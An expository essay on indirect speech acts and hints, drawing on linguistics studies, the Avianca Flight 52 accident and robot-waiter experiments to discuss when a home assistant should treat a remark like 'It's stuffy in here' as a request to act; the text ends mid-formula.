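# When an assistant should act on a hint: indirect requests and physical actions

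## Requests, hints and complaints: what a hearer has to infer

"It's stuffy in here" is a statement about the air in a room, but when someone says it to a home assistant that can open a window, it may also be a request to open one. Linguists call an utterance that does one thing by way of another, such as a request made through a statement, an indirect speech act. People use these with each other all the time and mostly understand them. A software assistant has the same words but usually less context. It has a microphone and perhaps a thermometer and a log of past commands, but it often can't tell whether someone is asleep under the window. If the assistant controls an actuator (a device through which software changes the physical world, such as a window motor, a heater, a lock or a robot arm), how it interprets the sentence can lead it to change something in the room.

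The speaker may want the window open, the fan on or the heating down. Or she may only be complaining, which means saying that something is unpleasant without wanting anyone to do anything about it. Before the assistant opens the window, it needs a licence to act, meaning sufficient reason to treat her words as permission for that particular action. An action she did not want is a mistaken action, and a failure to do something she did want is a missed request.

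### Speech acts

In lectures published in 1962 as *How to Do Things with Words*, the philosopher J. L. Austin argued that people who speak usually do something besides describe the world. He distinguished three acts. Someone who says "Open the window" utters a sentence with a meaning (the locutionary act), makes a request or gives an order in uttering it (the illocutionary act), and may get somebody to open the window (the perlocutionary act). Linguists generally use "speech act" to mean the illocutionary act.

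Grammar gives a hearer some help in working out what a speaker is doing. English has declarative, interrogative and imperative sentences, and speakers ordinarily use them to state, to ask and to request. Ruytenbeek, in *Indirect Speech Acts*, illustrates the exceptions with requests to open a window. "Open the window" is a direct request. "Can you open the window?" is literally a question about ability, and a speaker who uses it as a request makes the request in addition to asking the question. The linguist Jerrold Sadock pointed out that "Can you please close the window?" can only be a request, because "please" does not fit in that position in a real question about ability. "It's stuffy in here" contains no word that marks it as a request.

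### From the literal meaning to a request

In *Indirect speech acts*, Searle (1975) tried to explain how hearers understand a speaker when what the speaker means differs from what the sentence means. Hints are the first such case he lists. He argued that the hearer reasons from the literal meaning, using a theory of speech acts, background knowledge that both people share, and an assumption about conversation that Searle took from the philosopher Paul Grice.

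Speech act theory sets out four conditions for a successful request. The hearer must be able to do what is asked (Searle's preparatory condition), and the speaker must want it done (the sincerity condition). Her utterance must concern a future act by the hearer (the propositional content condition) and count as an attempt to get him to do it (the essential condition). Many polite formulas refer to one of these conditions. "Can you open the window?" concerns the hearer's ability, "I would like you to open the window" concerns the speaker's wish, and "You will open the window" concerns the future act.

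Grice's Cooperative Principle is that people in a conversation assume each remark suits the conversation's purpose at that point. He spelled it out in four maxims: speakers should give the right amount of information, be truthful, be relevant and be clear. When a remark seems to fall short, the hearer still assumes the speaker is cooperating and looks for a further meaning the speaker intended, which Grice called an implicature.

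Searle's own example was salt at a dinner table. With a window in its place, his reasoning runs as follows.

1. The speaker has asked whether the hearer can open the window.
2. The hearer assumes that she is cooperating, so her question has some point.
3. Nothing in the situation suggests that she is curious about his abilities for their own sake.
4. She probably knows already that he can do it.
5. So she probably means more than the question.
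6. Ability to do a thing is a preparatory condition on any request to do it.
7. A "yes" to her question would therefore establish that one condition for a request to open the window holds.
8. The room is warm, and people in warm rooms commonly open windows.
9. So she has alluded to a condition on a request for something she quite likely wants.
10. No other purpose is in sight, so she is probably requesting that he open the window.

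The conclusion is only probable, and Searle presents it that way. In another of his examples, someone answers "Let's go to the movies tonight" with "I have to study for an exam". Searle again takes ten steps to show that this is a refusal, and four of them include the word "probably". Any of the premises can also be false. Someone who installed a home assistant yesterday and asks "Can you open the window?" may not know whether the window has a motor. In that case step 4 is false, and the right response is to answer "yes".

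With "It's stuffy in here", the reasoning is weaker at two points. The first is the step from the literal meaning to a request. Everyone at the table knows that the hearer can reach the salt, so a literal question about his ability would be pointless, and he looks for another meaning. A remark about stale air may be worth making for its own sake. It may explain a headache or why the speaker is about to leave the room, or it may be small talk. The hearer can assume that the speaker is fully cooperative and still stop at the literal meaning. The second weak point is the choice of action. Searle noted that "It's cold in here" can serve as a request to shut the window or to turn on the heating, and the sentence doesn't indicate which.

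It is doubtful that people actually go through such steps. Ruytenbeek (2024), in *Indirectness*, reviews experiments, some of them his own, which indicate that hearers can understand an indirect request as a request without first interpreting it as something else. He thinks remarks like "It's cold in here" are different, because a hearer plausibly does take in the statement about the temperature and could explain afterwards why the speaker made it. Searle's steps are useful to someone building an assistant even if people don't follow them, because they list what has to be true for the interpretation to be correct, and a designer can check many of these conditions against sensors and settings.

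### A scale of directness

Most later work comparing requests across languages grades them on a scale from the Cross-Cultural Speech Act Realization Project, which Shoshana Blum-Kulka, Juliane House and Gabriele Kasper described in 1989. *Read the Room, Read the Image* (Kim, Chung and colleagues, 2026) adapts the scale to test how AI models interpret requests in pictured scenes, and illustrates each level with an example about a window.

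| Level | Example | What the words contain | Inference needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | "Open the window." | The action, as an imperative | None |
| Conventionally indirect | "Can you open the window?" | The action, in a fixed polite form | Whether the speaker is using the form in its usual way |
| Strong hint | "I wish we had some fresh air." | Something connected with the action | One step |
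| Mild hint | "The air feels stuffy." | Nothing connected with the action | Two steps or more |

On this scale, a hint is an utterance that may be a request but doesn't have the form of one. A strong hint mentions the thing wanted, here fresh air, so the hearer only has to make the connection to the window. With a mild hint, such as "It's stuffy in here", the hearer must first infer the wish for fresh air. Mild hints are the bottom level of the scale, and the models that Kim and colleagues tested did worst on them.

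The scale grades only requests, a limitation that matters a good deal for machines. Whoever places "The air feels stuffy" on it has already decided that the speaker wanted something, and every item in the test by Kim and colleagues is likewise an indirect request. A hearer in a living room cannot assume this, because people also say the same sentence just as a remark. A low position on the scale shows how much the hearer must infer, but not how often people who say such things want anything done.

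Ruytenbeek disputes the usual label for the two lower levels, "non-conventional". In his view, saying that something is unpleasant is a recognised way of asking for a remedy, just as asking whether someone can do something is a recognised way of asking them to do it. That seems right as a description of how people talk, and it is a reason to treat complaints as possible requests. But the convention establishes only that a complaint can be a request, so the hearer still has to work out whether a particular complaint is one and what would satisfy it.

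### Why people hint

The standard explanation for why people hint instead of saying "Open the window" is politeness. A speaker who uses an imperative presumes that the hearer will comply, which can sound like a claim of rank between friends or colleagues. In their 1987 politeness theory, Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson described hinting as going "off record". The speaker leaves the request unspoken, so the hearer can ignore it without refusing anything. How well this explanation holds depends on the language. Kim and colleagues cite research on Japanese and Korean in which deference rests on rank, status and age, so a direct request with the right honorifics may be polite. Users also don't need to be polite to a window motor, which is some reason to think that a user who wants the window open would simply say so. But users may still hint out of habit, and other people are often in the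 room.

Speakers also hint so that they can deny having asked. Pinker, Nowak and Lee (2008), in *The logic of indirect speech*, modelled this with a driver who faces a traffic ticket and considers bribing the officer. Let the bribe cost *c₀*, the ticket *c₁* and an arrest for bribery *c₂*, in rising order, and let *q* be the share of officers who are honest. Silence costs the driver *c₁*. An open offer costs *qc₂* + (1 − *q*)*c₀* on average. A veiled offer ("Is there some way we could take care of it here?") costs *qc₁* + (1 − *q*)*c₀*, because a corrupt officer accepts it and an honest one has too little evidence for an arrest. The veiled offer therefore costs less than either alternative whenever there are officers of both kinds. This result depends on the honest officer needing plainer words than the corrupt one before he acts. If both become steadily more likely to act as the words get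 plainer, and at the same rate, a hint is never the best choice.

The stakes are smaller at home, but the structure is similar. If a woman's partner likes the room warm, she can say "It's stuffy in here" to invite him to open the window, and still be free to say that she was only remarking on the air. Monaco, in *Insinuations, Indirect Speech Acts, and Deniability*, uses this deniability to separate hints from fixed polite forms. A diner who stretches towards the salt and asks "Can you reach the salt?" cannot afterwards deny having asked for it. Monaco adds that a speaker may choose deniable words with no intention of ever using the denial, so a hint is poor evidence that someone is being evasive. Experimental support for the deniability account is recent and somewhat indirect. Gotzner and Scontras (2026), in *Speakers Use Indirect Language to Pursue Their Own Goals*, varied how a speaker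 usually talks and asked how people then understood phrases such as "not happy" and "not sad". Hearers interpreted the two asymmetrically when the speaker regularly used loopholes, and the pattern that politeness theories predict did not appear. The study tested adjectives, so it applies to requests only by analogy. Still, if some users hint so that they can later deny having asked, an assistant that acts on the hint at once takes that option away.

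### Four questions before acting

A person who hears "It's stuffy in here" and gets up to open the window has answered several questions at once, usually without noticing. For a machine, it helps to treat these questions separately.

1. Was this a request? The answer lies in the speaker's intention. *Theory of Mind and the brain substrates*, a 2025 paper on how people understand communicative actions, distinguishes the intention to inform, the intention to obtain something and the intention to express an assessment, as people do when they complain. One sentence about stuffy air can serve any of the three. It also matters whom the speaker was addressing. In The Takeout's *Ask The Salty Waitress*, an advice column, a diner describes murmuring to his girlfriend that a dish could have used some salt. A minute later the server put a salt shaker on the table without a word. He felt spied on, and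 wrote that if he had really wanted salt he would have asked.

2. For which action? Suppose the chance that the remark is a request is 0.8, and that half the people who make such a request want the window open, while the others want the fan, the air conditioning or the heating turned down. The chance that this speaker wants the window open is then 0.4. An assistant can be fairly sure that somebody wants something and still be more likely wrong than right about any one device.

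3. Did it come from someone entitled to ask? Searle's conditions for a request do not mention authority, and between people at a table they hardly need to, since anyone may ask for the salt and the hearer can use his own judgement. An assistant acts on other people's windows, locks and heating bills. A visiting child can make a perfectly clear request to unlock the front door, and the clarity of the request does nothing to show that the assistant should carry it out.

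4. Is the action acceptable if the guess is wrong? This depends on the action and its surroundings much more than on the sentence. Turning on a fan by mistake is a small nuisance. Opening a ground-floor window by mistake, at night, in an empty house, is a good deal worse, and the assistant might be equally confident in both cases.

A good answer to one of these questions does not make up for a bad answer to another. Most research on indirect speech deals with the first two because it studies understanding, which is complete once the hearer knows what the speaker meant. Entitlement and the consequences of error become pressing when the hearer is about to act.

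### When the response is a physical action

A spoken reply can suit two readings of a sentence at once. "It is a bit stuffy. Shall I open the window?" works whether the speaker was making a remark or a request. If the reply misses the point, the speaker loses a few seconds and can correct the misunderstanding in her next sentence. A motor, however, either opens the window or leaves it shut, and an open window stays open until somebody closes it, whether or not the speaker is still in the room. By then the room may be cold, or the cat may have got out. Reversibility, meaning how fully, quickly and easily someone can restore the earlier state, rarely matters when the response is a sentence, but it varies widely among the things a home assistant can do. Physical actions also affect people who took no part in the conversation, such as a partner who likes the room warm.

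A person who gets up to open a window takes several seconds to cross the room and reach for the handle. The speaker can see this happening and has time to say "Oh, leave it, I'm going out anyway." The helper will also notice if it is raining. An actuator, possibly in another room, can finish before anyone knows it has started, so a designer who wants a similar pause has to add one.

Failing to act on a hint can also cause harm, though usually not much when the hint is mild and the room is ordinary. A speaker who gets no response can say something plainer, and Pinker and colleagues describe people making increasingly direct remarks until one works. She can go from "It's stuffy in here" to "Can you open the window?" in a few seconds, if she notices that the hint failed and is able to wait and speak again. "It's hard to breathe in here" also describes the air without using the form of a request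 or mentioning a window, but an assistant that waits for plainer words may not get them.

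## How people respond to hints: shopkeepers, a cold room and Avianca Flight 52

For *Responding to Indirect Speech Acts* (1979), Herbert Clark had a caller telephone 950 shops, banks and restaurants around San Francisco to study how people respond to questions that may also be requests. The caller, a 23-year-old woman with a Californian accent, said "Hi", asked one question, thanked the merchant and wrote down the reply word for word. The merchants took her for a customer, so their replies show how people respond in ordinary business, when nobody has asked them to think about language.

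### What the merchants answered

Suppose she asks "Do you close before seven tonight?" The merchant can answer the question ("Yes"), answer it and add the closing time ("Yes, we close at six"), or give only the time ("Six"). A merchant who says just "Yes" is taking her words only as a question, while one who says just "Six" is taking them as a request for the closing time, phrased as a question to be polite. The table gives the results for nine of the wordings.

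| Question | Merchants | Answer only | Answer and information | Information only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Could you tell me what time you close tonight?" | 30 | 0% | 0% | 97% |
| "Would you mind telling me what time you close tonight?" | 30 | 0% | 23% | 70% |
| "Do you close before seven tonight?" | 30 | 13% | 57% | 27% |
| "Can you tell me" the savings rate? | 50 | 0% | 16% | 84% |
| "Are you able to tell me" the savings rate? | 50 | 4% | 30% | 64% |
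| Does a bottle of Jim Beam cost more than $5 (or $6)? | 100 | 22% | 31% | 46% |
| "Do you accept American Express cards?" | 20 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| "Do you accept credit cards?" | 45 | 44% | 38% | 16% |
| "Do you accept any kinds of credit cards?" | 39 | 10% | 56% | 33% |

The last three rows cover only restaurants that could have said yes. In rows below 100 per cent, the remaining responses were mostly refusals and misunderstandings.

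Clark turned these replies into two estimates. Let *q* be the probability, as the merchant sees it, that the caller seriously wants her question answered, and *r* the probability that she is requesting the information. If *a*, *b* and *c* are the shares of merchants who gave the answer only, both, and the information only, then

*q* = (*a* + *b*) / (*a* + *b* + *c*) and *r* = *b* / (*a* + *b*).

For "Do you close before seven tonight?" this gives *q* = 0.70/0.97 = 0.72 and *r* = 0.57/0.70 = 0.81. The formulas assume that a merchant decides first whether to answer the question and then whether to add the information. They also assume that a merchant who doesn't answer the question always gives the information, because a person who has picked up the telephone has to say something. He tried two other decision rules, but the data were not enough to distinguish between the three. None of the rules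 allows for a hearer who does nothing, although doing nothing is often the best choice for an assistant that overhears a remark about the air.

### What the merchants went by

Clark lists six things that hearers use to decide what a speaker means, and four of them are in the wording. The first is whether people regularly use that kind of question to make requests. They do with questions about ability, and merchants almost always took these as requests. The second is idiom. "Can you tell me" and "Are you able to tell me" have the same literal meaning, but 16 per cent of bank clerks answered "Can you" as a real question and 35 per cent answered "Are you able to" that way. The third is the word "please". Adding it to "Can you" lowered the 16 per cent to 8, although with 50 clerks per wording that could be chance. The fourth is how fully the wording spells out the action. "Do you have a price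 for" a bottle of whiskey doesn't specify what the merchant should do with the price, and 44 per cent of liquor merchants answered it as a real question. When the caller said "Could you tell me the price", 16 per cent did.

The remaining two are in the situation. If both people already know the answer to a question, the speaker probably wants something else. A shopkeeper knows his closing time but may have forgotten the price of a particular bottle. Merchants answered "Could you" literally 16 per cent of the time when the caller wanted a price, against 8 per cent when the caller wanted the closing time. This evidence is weak because the difference was only marginally significant, and over a third of the merchants had to leave the telephone to check the price, so a "Sure, just a moment" may have been courtesy.

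The evidence is much stronger for the last factor, what the hearer thinks the speaker is trying to do. In one experiment, a caller told 50 liquor merchants that she wanted to buy some bourbon and another 50 that she had $5 to spend. She then asked them all whether a bottle of Jim Beam cost more than $5. Of the merchants who had heard about the $5, 67 per cent answered yes or no, with or without the price, compared with 50 per cent of the others. The share was higher because someone with $5 to spend needs to know whether the bottle costs more than that.

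The restaurant calls show the same thing more clearly. A caller who asks about American Express probably has that card and wants to use it, so "Yes" is all she needs. All 20 restaurants that took the card answered only "yes", although they took other cards too. A caller who asks about "any kinds of credit cards" probably has several but not all, and needs to know whether the restaurant takes one of hers. In response to this question, 89 per cent of the restaurants named the cards they took. When a restaurant took no cards at all, 38 per cent of the replies to the general questions offered another way to pay, usually a personal cheque, although nobody had asked about cheques. The restaurateurs had worked out that the caller wanted to pay for dinner with something other than cash, and they helped her do so.

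An assistant needs the same kind of reasoning for sentences about the home. "Is the bedroom heater on?" may be a request to turn it on if the speaker is getting into bed in January, or to turn it off if she is leaving for the airport. The assistant can tell which action she might want only from her plan.

These results should be applied to a home with caution, for two reasons. First, all 950 calls asked for information that merchants give out as part of the job, and a wrong guess wasted only a few seconds. Clark thinks many of the restaurateurs who listed the cards they accepted were unsure whether the caller wanted the list and gave it in case she did. An assistant should not unlock a door just in case someone wants it unlocked. Second, none of the callers used a plain hint. Clark mentions "Stores seem to close early now" as a possible way to ask for a closing time, but no caller said it.

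He suggests that a speaker may mean a hint only half seriously. Someone who asks "What did you think of *Vanity Fair*?" may be hinting that the hearer should return the book to the library, while wanting him to see that he can take the hint or leave it. If so, some of the uncertainty about a hint lies in the speaker's own intention, and an assistant could not remove it by listening more carefully. An assistant that estimates a probability of 0.5 that a hint is a request might be unsure about a definite request, or it might have correctly understood a half-hearted one.

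### A cold car with a broken heater

Trott and Bergen (2018), in *Individual Differences in Mentalizing Capacity Predict Indirect Request Comprehension*, asked people to read short stories that end with a possible hint, such as "Man, it's really cold in here." In one story, the reader is driving in cold weather with a friend, Jonathan, and they stop for petrol. A warning light shows that the car's heating has broken. In one version, both of them see the light. In the other, Jonathan is in the shop when it comes on, and the reader doesn't tell him about it. In both versions, they drive off, and Jonathan shivers and makes the remark.

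Each of 42 participants read eight such stories. The speaker knew about the obstacle in four of them and did not in the other four. After each story, participants chose between two paraphrases. For the car story, these were a request to turn on the heater and a complaint that the heater was broken. Participants chose the request 76 per cent of the time when the speaker did not know about the obstacle and 30 per cent of the time when the speaker did. In a second experiment, with 83 new participants, the figures were 71 and 29 per cent.

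Trott and Bergen point out a flaw in their paraphrases. The complaint option mentioned the broken heater, so participants could pick the right paraphrase just by remembering what Jonathan knew, without deciding what he meant. In a third experiment, they instead asked 84 people to answer yes or no to whether the speaker was making a request. The gap shrank to 57 against 42 per cent but was still statistically reliable. This is the better estimate of how much the speaker's knowledge affects how people interpret the remark.

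A follow-up experiment ruled out the explanation that people hear a request whenever the speaker knows less than they do. Both people in each story knew about the obstacle, and the stories differed only in whether the speaker knew of a way around it. This time, participants heard a request 68 per cent of the time when the speaker knew of the solution and 31 per cent when the speaker did not.

These results make sense if a request is an attempt to get someone to do something. People rarely attempt what they believe to be impossible, and they cannot ask for a remedy they have never heard of. Whether a remark is a request therefore depends on what the speaker believes. In both versions of the Michigan story, the car is cold, the heater is broken, and the reader knows it. A hearer who considered only the state of the car would conclude that Jonathan was not asking for the heater in either version,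 and would misunderstand him in the one where he had been in the shop.

A home assistant easily makes this mistake, because its sensors measure the state of the house, not what the people in it know. Suppose the boiler failed at three o'clock and a woman comes home at six and says "It's cold in here." She may well be asking for heat, and the useful response is to tell her about the boiler. If she read the fault notice on her phone at four, the same words are more likely a complaint, and telling her again would only annoy her. A log of which notices each person has opened can therefore help the assistant interpret a remark, as a thermometer reading can. The follow-up experiment applies here too. A visitor who doesn't know that the windows have motors is probably not asking the assistant to operate them.

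People still disagreed when they had the whole story in front of them. In the yes-or-no experiment, only 57 per cent of responses called the remark a request when the speaker didn't know of any obstacle. When the speaker knew the obvious remedy was unavailable, 42 per cent still did, perhaps because participants thought of another remedy, such as a blanket. The speaker's knowledge had no effect, or the opposite effect, on 19 per cent of participants in the first experiment and 27.5 per cent in the second. To find out why people differed, Trott and Bergen had the later participants read a Hemingway story about a couple who break up on a fishing trip and explain what the characters thought and felt. Those who explained this better also took more account of what the speakers in the short stories knew, even after allowing for how well they had understood the plot.

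The participants had plenty of time and heard no tone of voice. *The Role of Prosody in Disambiguating English Indirect Requests* (Trott, Reed and colleagues, 2022) examines tone as a possible cue for sentences like "My office is really hot". People have less time in live conversation to consider what the other person knows, and Trott and Bergen leave open whether the effect would still occur there.

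### How far people agree

Orsini and Brunato (2025) measured the disagreement in *Direct and Indirect Interpretations of Speech Acts*. They wrote short Italian scenes about two people, Fausto and Margherita, and asked 21 native speakers to rate four interpretations of Fausto's last sentence from 1 (not plausible) to 5 (very plausible). One interpretation was the literal meaning, one was the indirect meaning, and two were decoys. Each person rated 27 of the 81 scenes.

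Some sentences appeared in two scenes, one favouring the indirect reading and the other the literal one. For example, Fausto and Margherita are going out to eat, and he asks, "Can you drive?" In one scene he is tired, so he probably wants her to drive. In the other she has a headache, so he may be checking that she is fit to. A third group of scenes used sentences with no conventional indirect meaning. In one, Margherita cannot find her phone, and Fausto asks whether she heard it ring in the kitchen earlier.

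| Type of scene | Indirect meaning (mean) | Literal meaning (mean) | Agreement (alpha) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional form, context favours indirect | 4.64 | 2.57 | 0.717 |
| Conventional form, context favours literal | 3.60 | 3.58 | 0.59 |
| No conventional form | 4.22 | 3.33 | 0.60 |

The last column is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. It was 0.642 over all scenes. That figure appears to include the decoys, which nearly everyone rated low, so it probably overstates agreement on the difficult choice.

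The middle row of the table is the most surprising, because Orsini and Brunato built those scenes to make the literal question the natural reading, yet raters still found the request just as plausible. The habit of hearing "Can you" as a request seems strong enough to compete with the context, though the habit varies from phrase to phrase. In one pair built on "Perché non...?" ("Why not...?"), raters preferred the indirect reading in both scenes, while in a pair built on "Si può sapere...?" ("Is it possible to know...?"), their preference switched completely with the context.

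The scenes without a conventional form are closest to hints, and raters often accepted both meanings of these scenes at once. Similarly, *Cognitive features of indirect speech acts* (2022) had found earlier that people were less certain how to understand indirect answers, such as declining cake by saying "I am on a diet", than direct ones. An assistant that reports 95 per cent confidence that a mild hint was a request is overconfident, because attentive people reading at leisure disagree about such hints.

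### Avianca Flight 52

The people in these experiments could misread a hint without consequence. On 25 January 1990, a Boeing 707 of the Colombian airline Avianca ran out of fuel on its way to John F. Kennedy airport in New York and crashed on Long Island, killing 73 of the 158 people on board. The crew had repeatedly told controllers that fuel was running out but had not declared an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published the exchanges in its accident report, *Avianca, the Airline of Columbia, Boeing 707-321B, HK 2016, Fuel Exhaustion* (1991).

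The weather was bad across the north-east, and controllers had made the flight circle in three places for a total of 77 minutes. At 20:44 a controller told the crew to expect to wait until 21:05. The first officer, who handled all the radio calls to US controllers, replied "I think we need priority". The controller asked how long they could wait and which airport they would use as an alternate. The first officer said they could wait about five minutes. When the controller asked about the alternate again, he answered "it was Boston but we can't do it now" and added that they would run out of fuel.

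The controllers did react. A second controller, who was listening in, was already telephoning the approach controllers at Kennedy and told them the flight could wait only five more minutes. He had missed part of the last message, so he did not tell them that the aircraft could no longer reach Boston. The approach controllers accepted the flight and put it into the normal landing sequence. At 20:54 one of them had it make another turn to space out the traffic. In the cockpit, the flight engineer remarked at 21:09 that the controllers already knew the aircraft was "in bad condition", and the first officer said "They are giving us priority". Six minutes later the tower told the crew they were third in line.

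The crew could not see the runway and abandoned the landing at 21:23. What followed lasted ten minutes:

- At 21:24:06 the captain told the first officer, "Tell them we are in emergency". The first officer read back the tower's new heading and added that they would try again and were "running out of fuel". The tower replied "Okay".
- The captain asked whether he had told them. "Yes sir, I already advised him," said the first officer.
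- At 21:25 the captain told him to say that they had no fuel. He confirmed an altitude and again added that they were running out of fuel. The controller gave him a heading.
- At 21:26 the controller proposed to take them about 15 miles north-east before turning back, and asked "is that fine with you and your fuel". The first officer answered, "I guess so thank you very much".
- At 21:32 two engines failed within seconds. The first officer reported this and said "we need priority please". The recording ends less than a minute later.

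At nearly every step the controllers heard that the flight had a fuel problem and did something about it, and one of them asked about the fuel directly, but they missed how serious the problem was. Every aircraft that circles for an hour is running low on fuel, and "priority" can mean anything from a slightly shorter wait to clearing the airspace. The crew thought they had asked for everything the controllers could give, but the controllers understood it as a small request. The first officer also mentioned fuel at the end of routine confirmations, so when the tower controller said "Okay", the controller may have been agreeing to the heading.

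Two other details matter for assistants. First, the warning lost part of its content when one controller passed it on to another, which can easily happen to a hint when the person relaying it heard only half. Second, the captain could not easily check what the first officer had told the controllers. The crew spoke Spanish among themselves, the first officer repeated the controllers' instructions in Spanish, and the captain twice asked what the controller had said. According to Code7700, a pilot-training website, the captain accepted the first officer's assurance that they had declared an emergency.

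The NTSB mainly blamed the crew for managing their fuel badly and failing to communicate an emergency before it ran out. It also criticised the Federal Aviation Administration's traffic management and the crew's failure to use their airline's dispatchers. Wind shear, fatigue and stress contributed to the failed landing. The NTSB also listed the lack of "standardized understandable terminology" for minimum and emergency fuel as a contributing cause. Clearer wording alone would not have fixed the fuel shortage, but declaring an emergency at 20:46, when the first officer said they could not reach Boston, would have given controllers 48 minutes to get the aircraft down.

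### Words with a fixed meaning

Annex 6 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation now gives pilots two phrases for reporting low fuel. Both depend on the final reserve, which is fuel that a flight should never plan to use. For a jet, this is enough for 30 minutes of circling.

| Phrase | When the pilot must use it | What it tells the controller |
|---|---|---|
| "Minimum fuel" | The flight has committed to one airport, and any change to its clearance may mean landing with less than the final reserve | There is no room for further delay, but this is not yet an emergency |
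| "Mayday, mayday, mayday, fuel" | The pilot calculates that the aircraft will land with less than the final reserve even at the nearest safe airport | This is an emergency |

The phrases remove the part of the inference that failed in 1990, because the controller has learned the same definitions as the pilot and does not have to judge how much the speaker means by "priority". Pilots use a calculation to decide when to use each phrase, so the choice does not depend on how worried, polite or fluent they are. A short phrase is also easier to relay without losing the important part. Aviation still relies on some inference, however. According to Code7700, controllers now respond better to "even the hint of an emergency", which suggests that some pilots still hint.

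### Could a household do the same?

A home assistant could require fixed wording too, and ignore everything else. One argument for this is that people already know some fixed forms, such as "Open the window" and "Can you open the window?" Clark collected results from his own and another researcher's experiments on eight requests that began "Can you tell me" or "Could you tell me". All but one of 363 people treated them as requests. An assistant that acted on such forms and not on remarks about the air would rarely mistake a complaint for a request.

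Requiring fixed wording would mean that people had to change how they talk. Trott and Bergen cite a 1981 study by the psychologist Raymond Gibbs in which over 80 per cent of the requests that participants produced were indirect. An indirect request can still have a conventional form, such as "Could you", so this figure is weaker evidence against fixed wording than it sounds. But it does show that most people do not naturally speak in commands, and some of what they say will be hints. Missing a hint about a window hardly matters, since the speaker can ask again.

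Emergencies are different, and Flight 52 doesn't support relying on special words for them at home. The captain explicitly told the colleague sitting beside him that he wanted to declare an emergency, but the word "emergency" never reached the controllers. This happened even though pilots train to use such words, hold licences that depend on that training and talk to controllers with matching training. A household can include children, guests, people with dementia and people speaking a second language, and no one can make them practise. Someone who is short of breath at three in the morning is also unlikely to remember the approved phrase.

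It seems reasonable for a household assistant to treat fixed wording as enough to show that the speaker is making a request, but not as permission to act on it, and not to treat the absence of fixed wording as proof that she wants nothing. If she says "It's hard to breathe in here", the assistant should ask about it, and the wording of its question matters. The controller who asked whether a 15-mile detour was "fine" made it easy for the first officer to agree politely, which he did. "Are you declaring an emergency?" would have been harder to answer with polite agreement. Similarly, the assistant should ask "Do you need help?" rather than "Is the air all right for you?"

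## Robots given indirect requests: the waiter, the tower and the tool table

A household assistant that accepted only fixed commands would make people change how they talk. In *Thank You for Sharing that Interesting Fact!*, Williams, Thames and colleagues (2018) tested how people cope with such a machine by having 49 people give orders to a small wheeled robot. The robot understood indirect requests for about half of them, while for the rest it carried out plain commands but took indirect requests literally. This was a Wizard-of-Oz study, in which a hidden person controlled the robot and participants were meant to think it was autonomous. Participants varied widely in whether they suspected this, but the most common answer was a firm no.

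### Ordering water from a literal waiter

Some participants ordered three courses, one at a time, from the robot, which acted as a waiter. For each order, it drove into the next room, where an assistant put a card for the dish on top of it, and drove back. The other participants sat in a room with three coloured towers of cans and told the robot which tower to knock down next. Williams and colleagues chose these tasks because people have settled customs for ordering in restaurants but none for asking someone to knock down cans.

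The literal robot obeyed "Bring me a salad" and even just "salad". For indirect requests it had a set of prepared replies.

| Request | Literal reply |
|---|---|
| "Could you bring me a salad?" | "Yes, I am able to do that." |
| "Could I get a salad?" | "Yes, that is permissible." |
| "I'd like a salad." | "Thank you for sharing that interesting fact." |
| "I'll have a salad." | "Thank you for sharing that interesting prediction." |
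| "You can bring me a salad." | "Thank you, but I am already aware of my capabilities." |
| "You should bring me a salad." | "Thank you for your suggestion." |

The robot then usually asked for the order again. One participant wanted a water and asked whether they could have one, whether they could order one and whether the robot could bring one. They also said that they would take one and would like one. The robot agreed that all this was possible and permissible, but stayed where it was. At one point the participant said nothing for 16 seconds. After about a dozen attempts they tried "My order is water", which worked because it directly answered the robot's "Please tell me your order." They then ordered cakes and noodles with the same wording, and never used an imperative.

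Of the 295 utterances that concerned the task, 52 per cent were indirect requests, and 69 per cent of participants made at least one. The share depended heavily on the setting. On average, indirect requests made up 75 per cent of a participant's utterances in the restaurant and 16 per cent in the tower task, with wide variation between people in both. Because the 52 per cent combines two very different situations, it would be a mistake to apply it to homes.

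The questionnaire doesn't support politeness as the explanation for the difference. Participants gave plain commands a median of 10 out of 10 for appropriateness, with no significant difference between the settings. They rated the indirect forms lower in the tower task than in the restaurant, with "Could I get" scoring 1 against 9.5 and "Could you" scoring 6 against 10. People seem to have used indirect requests in the restaurant because customers normally do, not because they thought a command would be rude. If so, people will probably ask an assistant to do a job such as closing the curtains in the same phrases they used to ask each other.

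### What the literal replies cost

Participants with the literal robot needed a median of six utterances to get their three orders carried out, and those with the other robot needed four. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that part of this difference is built into the experiment. The literal robot turned down every indirect request, so even one or two raised the count. The number of utterances also varied much more in the literal group, which suggests that most people needed a few extra utterances and some needed many more.

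Participants rated the literal robot, which answered "Could I get a salad?" with "Yes, that is permissible", significantly worse on ten questions than the robot that understood the request. Its median score for being easy to interact with was 8 out of 10, against 10 for the other robot. The scores were 7 and 10 for comprehension, and 2 and 1 for being annoying. The literal robot still scored well as a waiter, but people might be less forgiving of a heater that responded this way every evening.

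People did adapt to some extent. The median share of indirect requests was 1.0 with the robot that understood them and 0.4 with the literal one. When asked what they would do differently next time, seven participants, all of whom had used the literal robot, said they would be more direct. One wrote, "I would speak to the robot very literally, not like a human." Williams and colleagues had expected people to keep preferring indirect requests even when these failed, but concluded that their results didn't really support this. If the researchers had told participants at the start that only commands worked, some might never have tried anything else. A household could tell its members this, but a guest would still have to learn it from failed requests.

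Williams and colleagues also argue that indirect requests could be at least as big an obstacle for robots as speech recognition. Indirect requests made up 46 per cent of the average participant's utterances, so a robot that missed them all would fail on 46 per cent of utterances, whereas good speech recognition at the time got 6.9 per cent of words wrong. This comparison exaggerates the gap because one figure counts utterances and the other counts words. At 6.9 per cent per word, a five-word sentence has about a 30 per cent chance of containing an error, if errors are independent. Missed requests are still the larger problem in this experiment, but by less than the nearly sevenfold difference between the original figures.

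### From a form of words to an intention

Without a hidden operator, a robot needs its own way to work out what a speaker wants from an indirect request. Briggs, Williams and Scheutz (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Understand Indirect Speech Acts in Task-Based Interactions*, describe mechanisms that can handle every indirect form they had found in their experiments. They also report that people tend to give robots orders indirectly, but this finding draws partly on the same restaurant data as the waiter study, so it does not independently support that study.

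A companion paper, Briggs and Scheutz, in *Strategies and Mechanisms to Enable Dialogue Agents to Respond Appropriately*, sets out the rules that do this work. Each rule has the form

(*U*, *C*) → (*L*, *I*, *θ*).

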